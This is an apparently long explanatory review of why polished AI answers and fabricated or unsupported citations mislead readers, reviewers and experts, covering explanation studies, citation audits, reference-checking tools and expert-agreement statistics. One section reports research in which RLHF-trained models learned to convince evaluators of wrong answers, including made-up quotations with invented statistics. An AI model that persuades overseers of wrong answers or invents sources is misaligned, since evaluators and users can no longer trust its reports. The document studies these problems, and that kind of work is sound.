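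The students without explanations seem to have been guessing. If each question had five options, a pure guesser would get 20% right, and 25% of the wrong answers would fall on any particular wrong option, which almost exactly matches these students' results. The misled students therefore had little knowledge to check the explanations against, and they chose the promoted option in about 64% of all their answers. A qualified doctor would probably be misled less often.

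Correct explanations hardly helped, which is strange, because if students simply followed what they read, most of them should have reached the right answer. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, connect the result to evidence that ready-made answers lead to shallow learning. That might explain why students learned little, but not why they rejected a correct explanation while answering the question. Perhaps the correct explanations were less explicit about which option to choose. Until someone explains the difference, the trial is stronger evidence that explanations raise confidence than that false explanations persuade more than true ones.

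Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a larger experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with the help of an AI tool. Explanations written by a language model raised the accuracy of people without medical training by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when the tool was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, explanations raise average accuracy whenever the tool is right more than about 62% of the time (21 / 34). Average accuracy can therefore improve while people become more likely to accept the tool's mistakes.

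Primary care physicians in the same study resisted wrong advice much more. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians did best with the tool's prediction alone, and participants often found vague explanations more convincing. But even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. The teachers in Dong and colleagues' experiment had to score each video first, which may have protected them.

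Two other experiments found smaller effects. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's predictions more often when they came with a neutral explanation. Extremely persuasive explanations did not raise the rate further, possibly because readers noticed the attempt to persuade them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. This difference could easily be chance, though the data don't rule out a moderate harm. Explanations may do less harm when people have other evidence to judge by.

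### Training on approval

If raters reward polish, a model trained on their ratings can learn to produce more of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the second model predicts people will favour. Hosking and colleagues found early signs of this effect in Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF. Its answers were more assertive than those of other models with similar quality ratings. But the models differed in many other ways, so RLHF may not have been the cause.

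Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one.

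Training barely improved accuracy, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, their miss rate rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the passage task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% for programs. In the first version of the passage task, evaluators' overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

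Training made the model better at arguing for wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree, although details that look easy to check are only good evidence if someone has checked them.

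A later re-analysis casts doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such a model. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions they checked could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the passage supported it.

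Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one version of the passage task with a newer model, full passages and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw rewards rise while accuracy fell. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the earlier pattern did not return. The original result therefore depended on more than the shortened passages.

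They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators, so the rise in miss rates still stands for the outputs Wen and colleagues tested. These outputs show what can happen when a model is rewarded for persuasion and has no access to the facts, but they are weak evidence about how often normal RLHF has this effect, particularly on newer models.

### Why polish persuades

Psychologists have several explanations for these effects. Readers may find a sentence more believable because it is easy to read. If an answer makes a good overall impression, they may assume it is also good in ways they haven't checked, which is called the halo effect. They may also save effort by judging what they can see, such as length or tone, instead of what they would have to look up.

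Ease of processing could explain why people penalize bad grammar and favor vague explanations. It doesn't fit the results for length, because people trusted long explanations more than bare answers, which take less work to read. The results for complexity don't fit well either. When Hosking and colleagues had models write in simple or complex language, crowd workers marked errors in 5.1% of simple answers and 4.4% of complex ones, almost no difference. In Wen and colleagues' study, programs were harder to read after training, and evaluators missed more of their faults.

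Hosking and colleagues found more direct evidence for a halo effect. They sometimes showed crowd workers an answer to a different question. Such an answer is irrelevant, but its facts are as likely to be true as those in any other answer from the same model. The workers still marked it down for factual errors and for contradicting itself, though not for repetition, refusal or formatting. Their low opinion of the answer seems to have spread to the first two criteria. Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators confused their criteria in a similar way. Neither result shows how much of the trust in a polished answer comes from a halo effect.

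Crowd workers who spend less than three minutes on two answers are probably saving effort, but evaluators can also make more mistakes without trying less. In Wen and colleagues' study, student programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. The training had rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, and the students also wrote mostly simple tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. Equal time is less informative for the passage task, because evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training.

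Lack of knowledge probably matters too. A physician can compare an explanation with what she already knows, but a novice may have only the explanation. That would explain why physicians and lay people differed in the skin study, even if lay people have no special weakness for smooth prose. A reader who lacks both the knowledge to judge a claim and the time to look it up has little to go on except how the answer is written.

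### When good writing is a fair sign of accuracy

A reader who can't check a text may reasonably prefer polished writing, because people who check their facts often also take care over their prose. Hosking and colleagues found a similar pattern in the AI answers they checked, with factual errors in 18.6% of the complex answers and 25.0% of the simple ones. They checked only about 60 of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance.

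Polish can lose its value as a sign of accuracy. Suppose a pharmacist reads 100 drug summaries written by people, 60 of them accurate. Careful authors write well, so 80% of the accurate summaries are polished, compared with only 20% of the inaccurate ones.

| | Polished | Not polished |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 48 | 12 |
| Inaccurate | 8 | 32 |

Of the 56 polished summaries, 48 (86%) are accurate, compared with 12 of the 44 others (27%). If the pharmacist accepts the polished summaries and flags the rest, her miss rate and false-alarm rate are both 20%, which gives a respectable d′ of 1.68.

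Now suppose a language model writes 100 summaries, all polished but only 60 accurate. The pharmacist accepts them all, including the 40 inaccurate ones, so her miss rate rises from 20% to 100%. If she still gives a polished summary an 86% chance of being accurate, she is 26 percentage points too confident. She is applying the same rule just as carefully, but polish no longer helps her tell accurate summaries from inaccurate ones because it is equally common in both.

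A more accurate model would deserve more trust. If 95 of its 100 summaries were accurate, the pharmacist's 86% would be too low. But she would still need something other than polish to find the five inaccurate ones.

Developers can make at least one of these features informative again by matching an explanation's wording to the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose tone matched that confidence, such as "I am not sure" when it was low. For GPT-3.5, participants' ECE fell from 0.264 to 0.150, and their AUROC rose from 0.589 to 0.694. However, the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to produce good results on the same data. The improvement was smaller when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried (ECE 0.203, AUROC 0.649).

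Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. They were better at recognising which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace them with correct ones.

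## Why do false references pass review?

False references pass review mainly because few reviewers look references up, and an invented one looks much like a real one. When researchers tracked biology preprints that contained false references, they found about 85% of those references still in the published journal versions. Software can now catch many references to sources that don't exist. It is much less helpful when a real source doesn't support the claim, which is probably more common.

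### Existence, details and support

A reference implies that a source exists and that it supports the sentence citing it, as Topaz, Roguin and Gupta point out in *Fabricated citations* (2026). It also gives details such as authors, year and journal. A reviewer therefore has to check separately whether the source exists, whether the details are correct and whether the source supports the sentence.

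Suppose the chatbot in the lithium example had cited a real paper instead of inventing Halvorsen and Pritchard. The authors, year and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) are all correct, and the pharmacist finds the paper in seconds. But the paper reports lithium levels in patients taking paracetamol and never mentions ibuprofen. The reference passes on existence and details but fails on support. The 34% rise is still unfounded, and the pharmacist may be worse off because finding the paper has reassured her.

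A real reference with wrong details can be hard to tell from an invented one. Nature (2026) describes a reference whose title resembled that of a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, by the researcher Guillaume Cabanac. The reference listed the journal as *Nature*, where the work never appeared, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A lenient checker might call this a real paper with wrong details, and a strict one might call it an invention, but neither would have learned whether the source supported the claim it was cited for. The nursing specialist who searched for the rosacea chatbots' references also checked only whether they existed and whether their details were correct.

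Even real sources often fail to support the sentences that cite them. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, to ten models with web search. They downloaded the cited pages where they could and had GPT-4o-mini compare each citing sentence with its page. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% failed to support the sentence, and in most of those cases nothing on the page backed it. Of all citations, 27.1% were to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question, and 5.1% were to a source whose purpose conflicted with the question, such as an advertisement. The overlaps between these faults imply that about 53% of citations had at least one. The models gave about 11 citations per answer, so a reader is very likely to encounter a faulty one.

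Reputable-looking sources did not always support the claims they were cited for. GPT-5 rarely chose unsuitable sources (8.0% of citations), but 42.3% of its citations failed on support. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources in 30.1% of its citations, but only 12.3% failed on support. A reviewer who judged the two models by the names of the sites they cited would trust GPT-5 more, even though its citations failed on support more often.

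The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small and fairly old model, though its labels agreed well with those of human annotators. Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because many of the pages they failed to download were on forums, where they expected more problems. That argument is stronger for suitability than for support, because if a download missed the table or paragraph that backed a sentence, the judge would have counted a sound citation as a failure.

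### How references affect readers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 12,000 votes cast in spring 2025 by users of a section of Chatbot Arena. Each vote compared two anonymous chatbots that could search the web. The researchers added features of the answers to a model of the votes, much as in style control. The number of citations had a positive coefficient (0.209), so users tended to prefer the answer with more citations.

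For about 800 conversations, a language model also classified each cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If the citation counts were standardized, as is usual in such models, an answer with one standard deviation more of either kind would win about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal answer.

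These are correlations. Models that searched more widely cited more sources and may also have written better answers. In one product, the version that took in more search results won 63.9% of its contests, compared with 57.6% for the version that took in fewer. Still, if voters had been checking whether the sources supported the answers, irrelevant citations should have done worse than supporting ones, and they hardly did.

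*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment from March 2024. Its 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and rated ChatGPT's answers for trustworthiness from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations were either links from a Google search on the answer or random links from other people's questions.

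People trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no further than one did. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones but, according to the paper's abstract, still raised it compared with no citations.

The design helps explain this. Each citation appeared as a bare number, and participants saw the web address only if they hovered over it. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (just under 10%), and even then they may have read only the address. For the other answers, nothing on the screen distinguished a random link from a relevant one, although participants who had caught one bad link may have rated later answers lower too.

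Participants who checked an answer's citations also trusted that answer less. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that doubt leads people to check. Checking the citations could also have lowered their trust.

Irrelevant citations did nearly as well as supporting ones in Search Arena, while random citations did worse than relevant ones for Ding and colleagues. Both results can be right because the citations were bad in different ways. In Search Arena, a model had found the irrelevant pages for the user's own question, so they were probably on the right topic but failed to support a particular sentence. A voter could discover that only by reading the page. The random citations were links taken from other people's questions, which look wrong from the address alone.

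The tasks differed too. A voter with two answers side by side can see that one has more citations, while a participant who only sees answers with five citations can't make that comparison. People can also vote for an answer because it is more useful, without trusting it more. An invented paper with a plausible title is closer to the Search Arena case, since it is on topic and readers won't spot the fabrication at a glance.

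### Two audits of the scientific literature

In May 2026, two research groups published large audits of false references in scientific papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. They matched 95.1% to entries in two large indexes. They then set aside items that did not look academic, repaired garbled titles and searched again. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

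Some real references always fail such a search, so Zhao and colleagues subtracted the unmatched rate from before chatbots came into wide use. In August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. Projecting to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they had sampled one paper in ten.

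This method estimates the total number of false references without identifying which ones are false. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise the estimate. AI is still the most likely main cause, because papers whose prose showed more signs of AI writing had more unmatched references.

Topaz and colleagues looked for individual fabricated references in nearly 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central. For each reference with an identifier, their system checked whether the identifier led to the publication described. If it didn't, the system searched for the title in four databases and classed the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

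Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. One paper can contain several. The share of papers with at least one rose from about 3.5 to 36 per 10,000 (from 1 in 2,828 to 1 in 277).

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million, from four collections | 2.5 million, from PubMed Central |
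| References | 111 million | 97.1 million with an identifier, out of 125.6 million |
| What counts as false | Unmatched titles above the earlier baseline | Identifier leads elsewhere and no database has the title |
| Identifies individual references? | No | Yes |
| Main result | 146,932 in 2025 (projected) | 4,046 from January 2023 to February 2026 |
| Rate in PubMed Central, late 2025 | 27 per 10,000 references | About 1.3 per 10,000 references checked |

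The last row gives the two audits' rates in the same unit. Topaz and colleagues' rate for the last quarter of 2025 was 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so that is 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive is about 20 times higher.

The gap probably comes mostly from the 28.5 million references that Topaz and colleagues left out. A paper that doesn't exist normally has no identifier, so most fabricated references should be among those without one. A reader made this point in a comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). If Zhao and colleagues are right, and nearly all fabricated references lack identifiers, a little over 1% of the references without one would be fabricated, which is believable. But Zhao and colleagues may also have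 counted some real works as fabricated because the databases lacked them.

Topaz said in an interview that the system was 91% accurate (林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*). If that means 91% of the flagged references were fabricated, about 360 of the 4,046 were not. The validation used 500 records and did not measure how many fabrications the system missed. The count is therefore good evidence that fabricated references have increased, but a poor estimate of the total. Zhao and colleagues don't classify individual references, so they have no comparable error rate. They consider their estimate conservative because they tested only whether titles exist.

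Neither group could establish who or what invented a given reference. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* notes that paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, and changes in which journals the archive includes may also have contributed to the rise. Authors who insist on references when prompting an AI system may get more fake ones. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) tested four AI systems on 36 academic documents they were asked to write, and found more invalid references when the prompt set stricter citation requirements.

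### How much review removes

Zhao and colleagues traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained, while journals and authors had removed the rest. The figure covers only preprints that a journal accepted, so it leaves out any false references that journals stopped by rejecting the paper.

Moderators at arXiv do not audit reference lists, but the manuscripts they rejected contained hallucinated references at 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the false references passed moderation. Journal prestige gave limited protection. Among biomedical journals, the highest-impact tenth had fewer hallucinated references and the lowest-impact tenth had more, but there was no steady trend in between.

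A reviewer who checks a few references at random will usually miss a fake. In Topaz and colleagues' audit, 91% of the papers with fake references had only one or two. If one of a paper's 50 references is fake, a reviewer who looks up five has a 10% chance of finding it. If two are fake, the chance of finding at least one is 19%. To have a 90% chance of finding a single fake, the reviewer would have to look up 45 references, which would take an hour and a half at two minutes each.

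Looking up only the suspicious references doesn't help much when the fabricated ones look real. Those in the Lancet audit were on topic, correctly formatted and credited to real researchers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) consider it almost impossible to spot such references by hand outside one's own field. They found that the number of papers with hallucinated references at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

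Even an author who checks citations can miss a fabricated one. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary. He told 林 that he had made a point of checking every citation because he knew chatbots invent references. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor queried a reference, which turned out to be a nonexistent paper the chatbot had inserted. CBS News reports that the reference had already passed several layers of peer review. "I felt deeply embarrassed," Topaz told Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, and the episode led him to start the audit.

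It is unclear from his accounts whether the false reference was already there when he checked or was added in a later round. If it was added later, his check may have been sound for the draft he read. Rodrigues and colleagues' design agents made far fewer false claims once they had to see measurements of the final version of a part, and requiring a check of the final version would suit reference lists too.

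### A commentary in PNAS

On 29 September 2025, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published "Curiouser and curiouser", a commentary on immune tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain. Its two authors worked at Ariel University and Tel Aviv University. The journal retracted the commentary on 6 July 2026, and *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes what had happened.

The editors had noticed citations they could not verify. The authors explained that they had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in a medical database, and asked it to turn them into formatted references. They did not check the references before submitting. The commentary listed a little over ten, most of which did not appear in public databases. The authors had also used AI to make the commentary's figure, which the journal's rules forbid.

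If that account is right, the authors started from real papers, which they may have read and understood, and the references apparently went wrong at a clerical step. Typing each number into PubMed would have brought up the correct record, but the output of a language model that doesn't look the number up is only a guess. An invented reference is therefore weak evidence that an author read nothing, though readers still can't trace the claim to its source.

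The false references stayed in print for nine months in a leading journal, which is still a better outcome than most. According to Retraction Watch, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the 2,810 papers in the Lancet audit when the researchers looked in February 2026. Publishers had corrected or retracted about 45 of them (1.6%).

Editors disagree about what should happen to the rest. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former medical journal editors, want every paper with a hallucinated reference retracted, partly so that authors take more care. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the invented sources, as they might in one paper where 18 of 30 references were fabricated, and would correct the others. His rule is fairer to an author with one false reference, but an expert has to judge how much the argument depends on each false reference. That may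 be one reason why so little gets corrected.

False references may also pass because someone has manipulated the peer review. 李 and 梅 describe a paper on biased algorithms that the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted in May 2026 because of references invented by AI. The journal found signs of such manipulation, so the paper might never have reached more careful reviewers.

### What automated checking can and cannot remove

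On 28 November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) ran a headline saying that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Software could plausibly eliminate new references to non-existent papers if journals run it on the final manuscript and someone follows up its warnings. Some journals, including *Science*, already use automated checks. *Science* told reporters that it had found no false references in its published papers. Checks on the final manuscripts for the computational linguistics association's 2026 conference found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

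The tools available to everyone else raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand. Thirty-three were invented or had serious faults, such as wrong authors or a DOI that led nowhere. The last column gives d′, calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | d′ |
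|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.86 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 1.60 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 1.44 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 0.69 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | −0.06 |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged half of the real ones. HalRef did no better than chance, possibly because it was built for papers in one layout. The test covered just three documents, so the ranking could easily change with others.

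False alarms matter more in ordinary papers, where false references are rare. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, there would be 27 false references among 10,000 from PubMed Central. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would catch 26 of them but also flag about 5,060 real references, so an editor would soon stop reading its reports.

Better matching could remove most of that burden. Zhao and colleagues' system left 1.54% of references unmatched before the Google Scholar search, which is less than one query on average for a paper with 50 references. Their system had an easier task because it set aside items that did not look academic and often worked from structured records, whereas the tools had to extract references from a PDF. Journals that receive reference lists as structured data would have the same advantage. Topaz told 林 that the technology for checking references before peer review is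 ready, and that the remaining obstacles are cost and habit.

Software that checks whether references exist will still make mistakes. It can flag a real book or report that no database covers, and it can pass an invented paper that a database lists. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one such "ghost" to papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Their own system accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so it would accept an invented title that enough authors had copied from one another.

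Checking new submissions also does nothing about the false references already in print. Topaz considers cleaning those up the hardest task, because it would mean screening millions of papers and no institution wants to do it.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is a different problem, because the checker has to read the source. Seo and colleagues automated this for web pages but could not download the pages at about 42% of the addresses their models had cited, and many journal articles are behind paywalls. Models that review whole papers may catch some unsupported claims. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations are a bigger problem than invented ones, and added, "We are far from being able to even detect them". For now, even when software has matched all 50 references in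 a manuscript, the editor still needs someone who knows the field to read the papers cited for its main claims.

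## How far can expert grades serve as the standard?

Expert grades are a good standard for the claims the experts checked, but a doubtful one for everything else. An editor who finds an expert reviewer therefore still has to ask which claims in the manuscript the reviewer checked. A wrong suggestion can mislead even very experienced specialists, and experts often disagree.

### Knowing the field and checking the claim

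A professor of pharmacology who only reads the lithium answer still gives an impression rating, though she is more likely than the pharmacist's colleague to notice a dangerous dose. That advantage may shrink once she has seen a plausible answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

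| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to choose the right category when given a wrong suggestion, but they still misread more than half of those mammograms. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on those cases would have seen little benefit from experience.

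The researchers chose the suggestions themselves rather than using an AI system, and the first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment also can't show how accurate the radiologists would have been alone. Correct suggestions may have helped them, so wrong ones may explain only part of the gap between the two columns.

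*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include readings without AI, and its result for experts is more reassuring. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries), once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23% when they saw the false marking. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on the experts.

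The two tasks may differ in how easily an expert can check the AI's output by looking at the scan. A false marking points to one spot, which someone who knows the anatomy can inspect. A BI-RADS category is a judgement of degree, so a suggestion has more room to sway the reader. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, describes similar effects elsewhere. Clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable, and pathologists followed it on hard cases.

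In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers the evidence of such harm too limited to show how large or lasting the harm is, because it comes from single or weakly designed studies. The imaging experiments also tested pictures rather than prose, so they are only indirect evidence about specialists who read a chatbot's answer.

### Experts compared with an instrument

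Researchers can rarely say how often an expert's grade is wrong, because they have nothing better to compare it with. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) training is an exception. In *Complementary Error Patterns Between Human Evaluators and GPT-4o in Video-Based Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026), certified instructors graded 110 members of the public who performed chest compressions on a manikin. Sensors in the manikin recorded hand position, compression rate and depth, and whether the chest rose fully between compressions (recoil). The instructors marked each of these as adequate or inadequate without seeing the sensor data.

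| | Adequate work that instructors passed | Inadequate work that they failed | Grades that matched the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position | 84.3% | 25.9% | 70.0% |
| Compression rate | 82.6% | 29.7% | 51.8% |
| Compression depth | 81.2% | 47.8% | 67.3% |
| Full recoil | 77.8% | 24.6% | 46.4% |

Park and colleagues call the first column sensitivity and the second specificity. The second matters more for knowing how many faults the instructors missed. They missed 52% to 75% of the inadequate work, depending on the skill.

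The percentages imply that, by the sensors' standard, 64 of the 110 participants compressed at an inadequate rate, and that the instructors passed 45 of them. If the instructors had failed everyone on compression rate, their grades would have matched the sensors 58% of the time instead of 52%.

Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to leniency, because instructors tend to give learners the benefit of the doubt, but leniency can't fully explain the recoil grades. Instructors passed 78% of the participants with adequate recoil and 75% of those without it, so their d′ was close to zero. A lenient grader who could see the difference would still fail a larger share of the bad performances than of the good ones. These instructors apparently could not see it and passed learners when in doubt. Someone who grades a well-written AI answer without looking anything up may likewise give its references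 the benefit of the doubt.

Two weeks later, the same instructors graded the performances again from video, and their grades for compression rate were consistent but often wrong. They gave the same grade as before in 103 of 110 cases (93.6%). Given the accuracy of each round, 52 of those repeated grades were right and 51 were wrong. The instructors had prepared by grading 20 practice videos and settling their differences by discussion, without using the sensors.

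Memory may have made the second round look more consistent than it was. The seven instructors all worked with one hospital's training centre and had taught CPR for an average of three years, so others might do better. The sensors' limit may also have been stricter than one a sensible instructor would use. But a person watching compressions at around two per second can only roughly judge the rate, and neither experience nor discussion with colleagues lets them measure it.

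### What agreement between experts can show

Where no instrument exists, researchers often ask several experts and treat their agreement as a sign that the grades are sound, but experts agree less than researchers assume. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI to judge AI-written research reports. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, and five people judged each pair. Two experts who saw the same pair preferred the same report 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

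An average agreement of 58% means that all five judges agreed on at most three of the ten pairs of reports. A unanimous vote gives 100% agreement between pairs of judges, a 4–1 vote gives 60%, and a 3–2 vote gives 40%, so four unanimous votes would have raised the average to at least 64%.

Disagreement among experts also limits how well any other grader can appear to do. A grader who always sided with the majority would have agreed with individual experts on only 72% to 78% of their judgements, depending on how the votes were split. Artiles and colleagues' LLM judge reached 68%, which should be compared with that ceiling rather than with 100%. The experts' majority may still have been wrong. Choosing the better of two research reports is partly a matter of taste, and nobody had a correct answer to check their choice against.

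Because some agreement arises by luck, researchers usually report a figure that corrects for it. The most common is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. For the research reports, *p*ₒ is 0.58 and *p*ₑ is 0.50, so kappa is 0.16.

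Rare errors can make plain agreement very misleading. Suppose two pharmacists each grade the same 100 chatbot answers. Each flags five as wrong, but they flag different ones:

| | Second pharmacist flags | Second pharmacist passes |
|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist flags | 0 | 5 |
| First pharmacist passes | 5 | 90 |

They agree on 90 of 100 answers. By chance, both would flag an answer 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time and both would pass it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, which adds up to 90.5%. So:

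κ = (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

The pharmacists agree 90% of the time but slightly less often than chance would predict. If they had each flagged half the answers and still agreed on 90 of 100, kappa would be 0.80. The same percentage of agreement can give a high or a very low kappa depending on how common the errors are, which statisticians call the kappa paradox.

Park and colleagues avoided the paradox by using Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently. For the two pharmacists, AC1 is about 0.89, and any value above 0.80 counts as "almost perfect" on the scale they used. That label would be misleading here, because the two pharmacists never flagged the same answer. AC1 is a reasonable guide to how often a second grader would change a verdict, and most verdicts here are passes. Kappa is more useful for finding the errors, and the table of counts is more useful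 than either.

An agreement figure can't show who is right. All ten flagged answers may contain errors, in which case each pharmacist missed half of them, or all ten may be sound. To find out, someone has to look up the disputed claims in those ten answers. This is much less work than checking all 100, but it won't catch errors that both pharmacists missed.

Medical experts disagree for reasons that better statistics won't remove. For *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), seven clinicians labelled the type and risk of hallucinations in AI output about 20 published case reports. The study measured agreement with a version of the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number that either of them used. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education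 and healthcare*, describe the agreement as moderate. A moderate score on this index is not comparable with a moderate kappa, because the Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance.

A patient can have several diseases at once, so an unexpected diagnosis from a chatbot may be an invention or a good idea that deserves a test. A doctor with a few minutes per case often can't tell which. A written standard helps only partly. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* cites an earlier study in which three oncologists compared ChatGPT's cancer treatment recommendations with published guidelines, and all three agreed in only 61.9% of cases.

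Training and clearer rubrics can raise agreement, but the CPR instructors' repeated grades show that agreement can be high while accuracy is poor. Disagreement is more informative, because when two experts give opposite verdicts on the same factual claim, at least one of them is wrong. The record should keep both verdicts until somebody has checked the claim.

### What experts add to a database search

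Software that looks up references can't judge whether an answer would harm someone who followed it. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a *BMJ Open* study that graded answers for this risk. In February 2025, researchers asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person towards ineffective treatment or harm when followed without professional guidance.

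The researchers rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic, including roughly 20% as highly problematic. They also looked for false balance, in which an answer gives scientific and unscientific claims equal standing. Checking claims one by one would not catch an answer that described chemotherapy and a herbal diet correctly and cited real papers on both, but misled a cancer patient by presenting them as two reasonable options.

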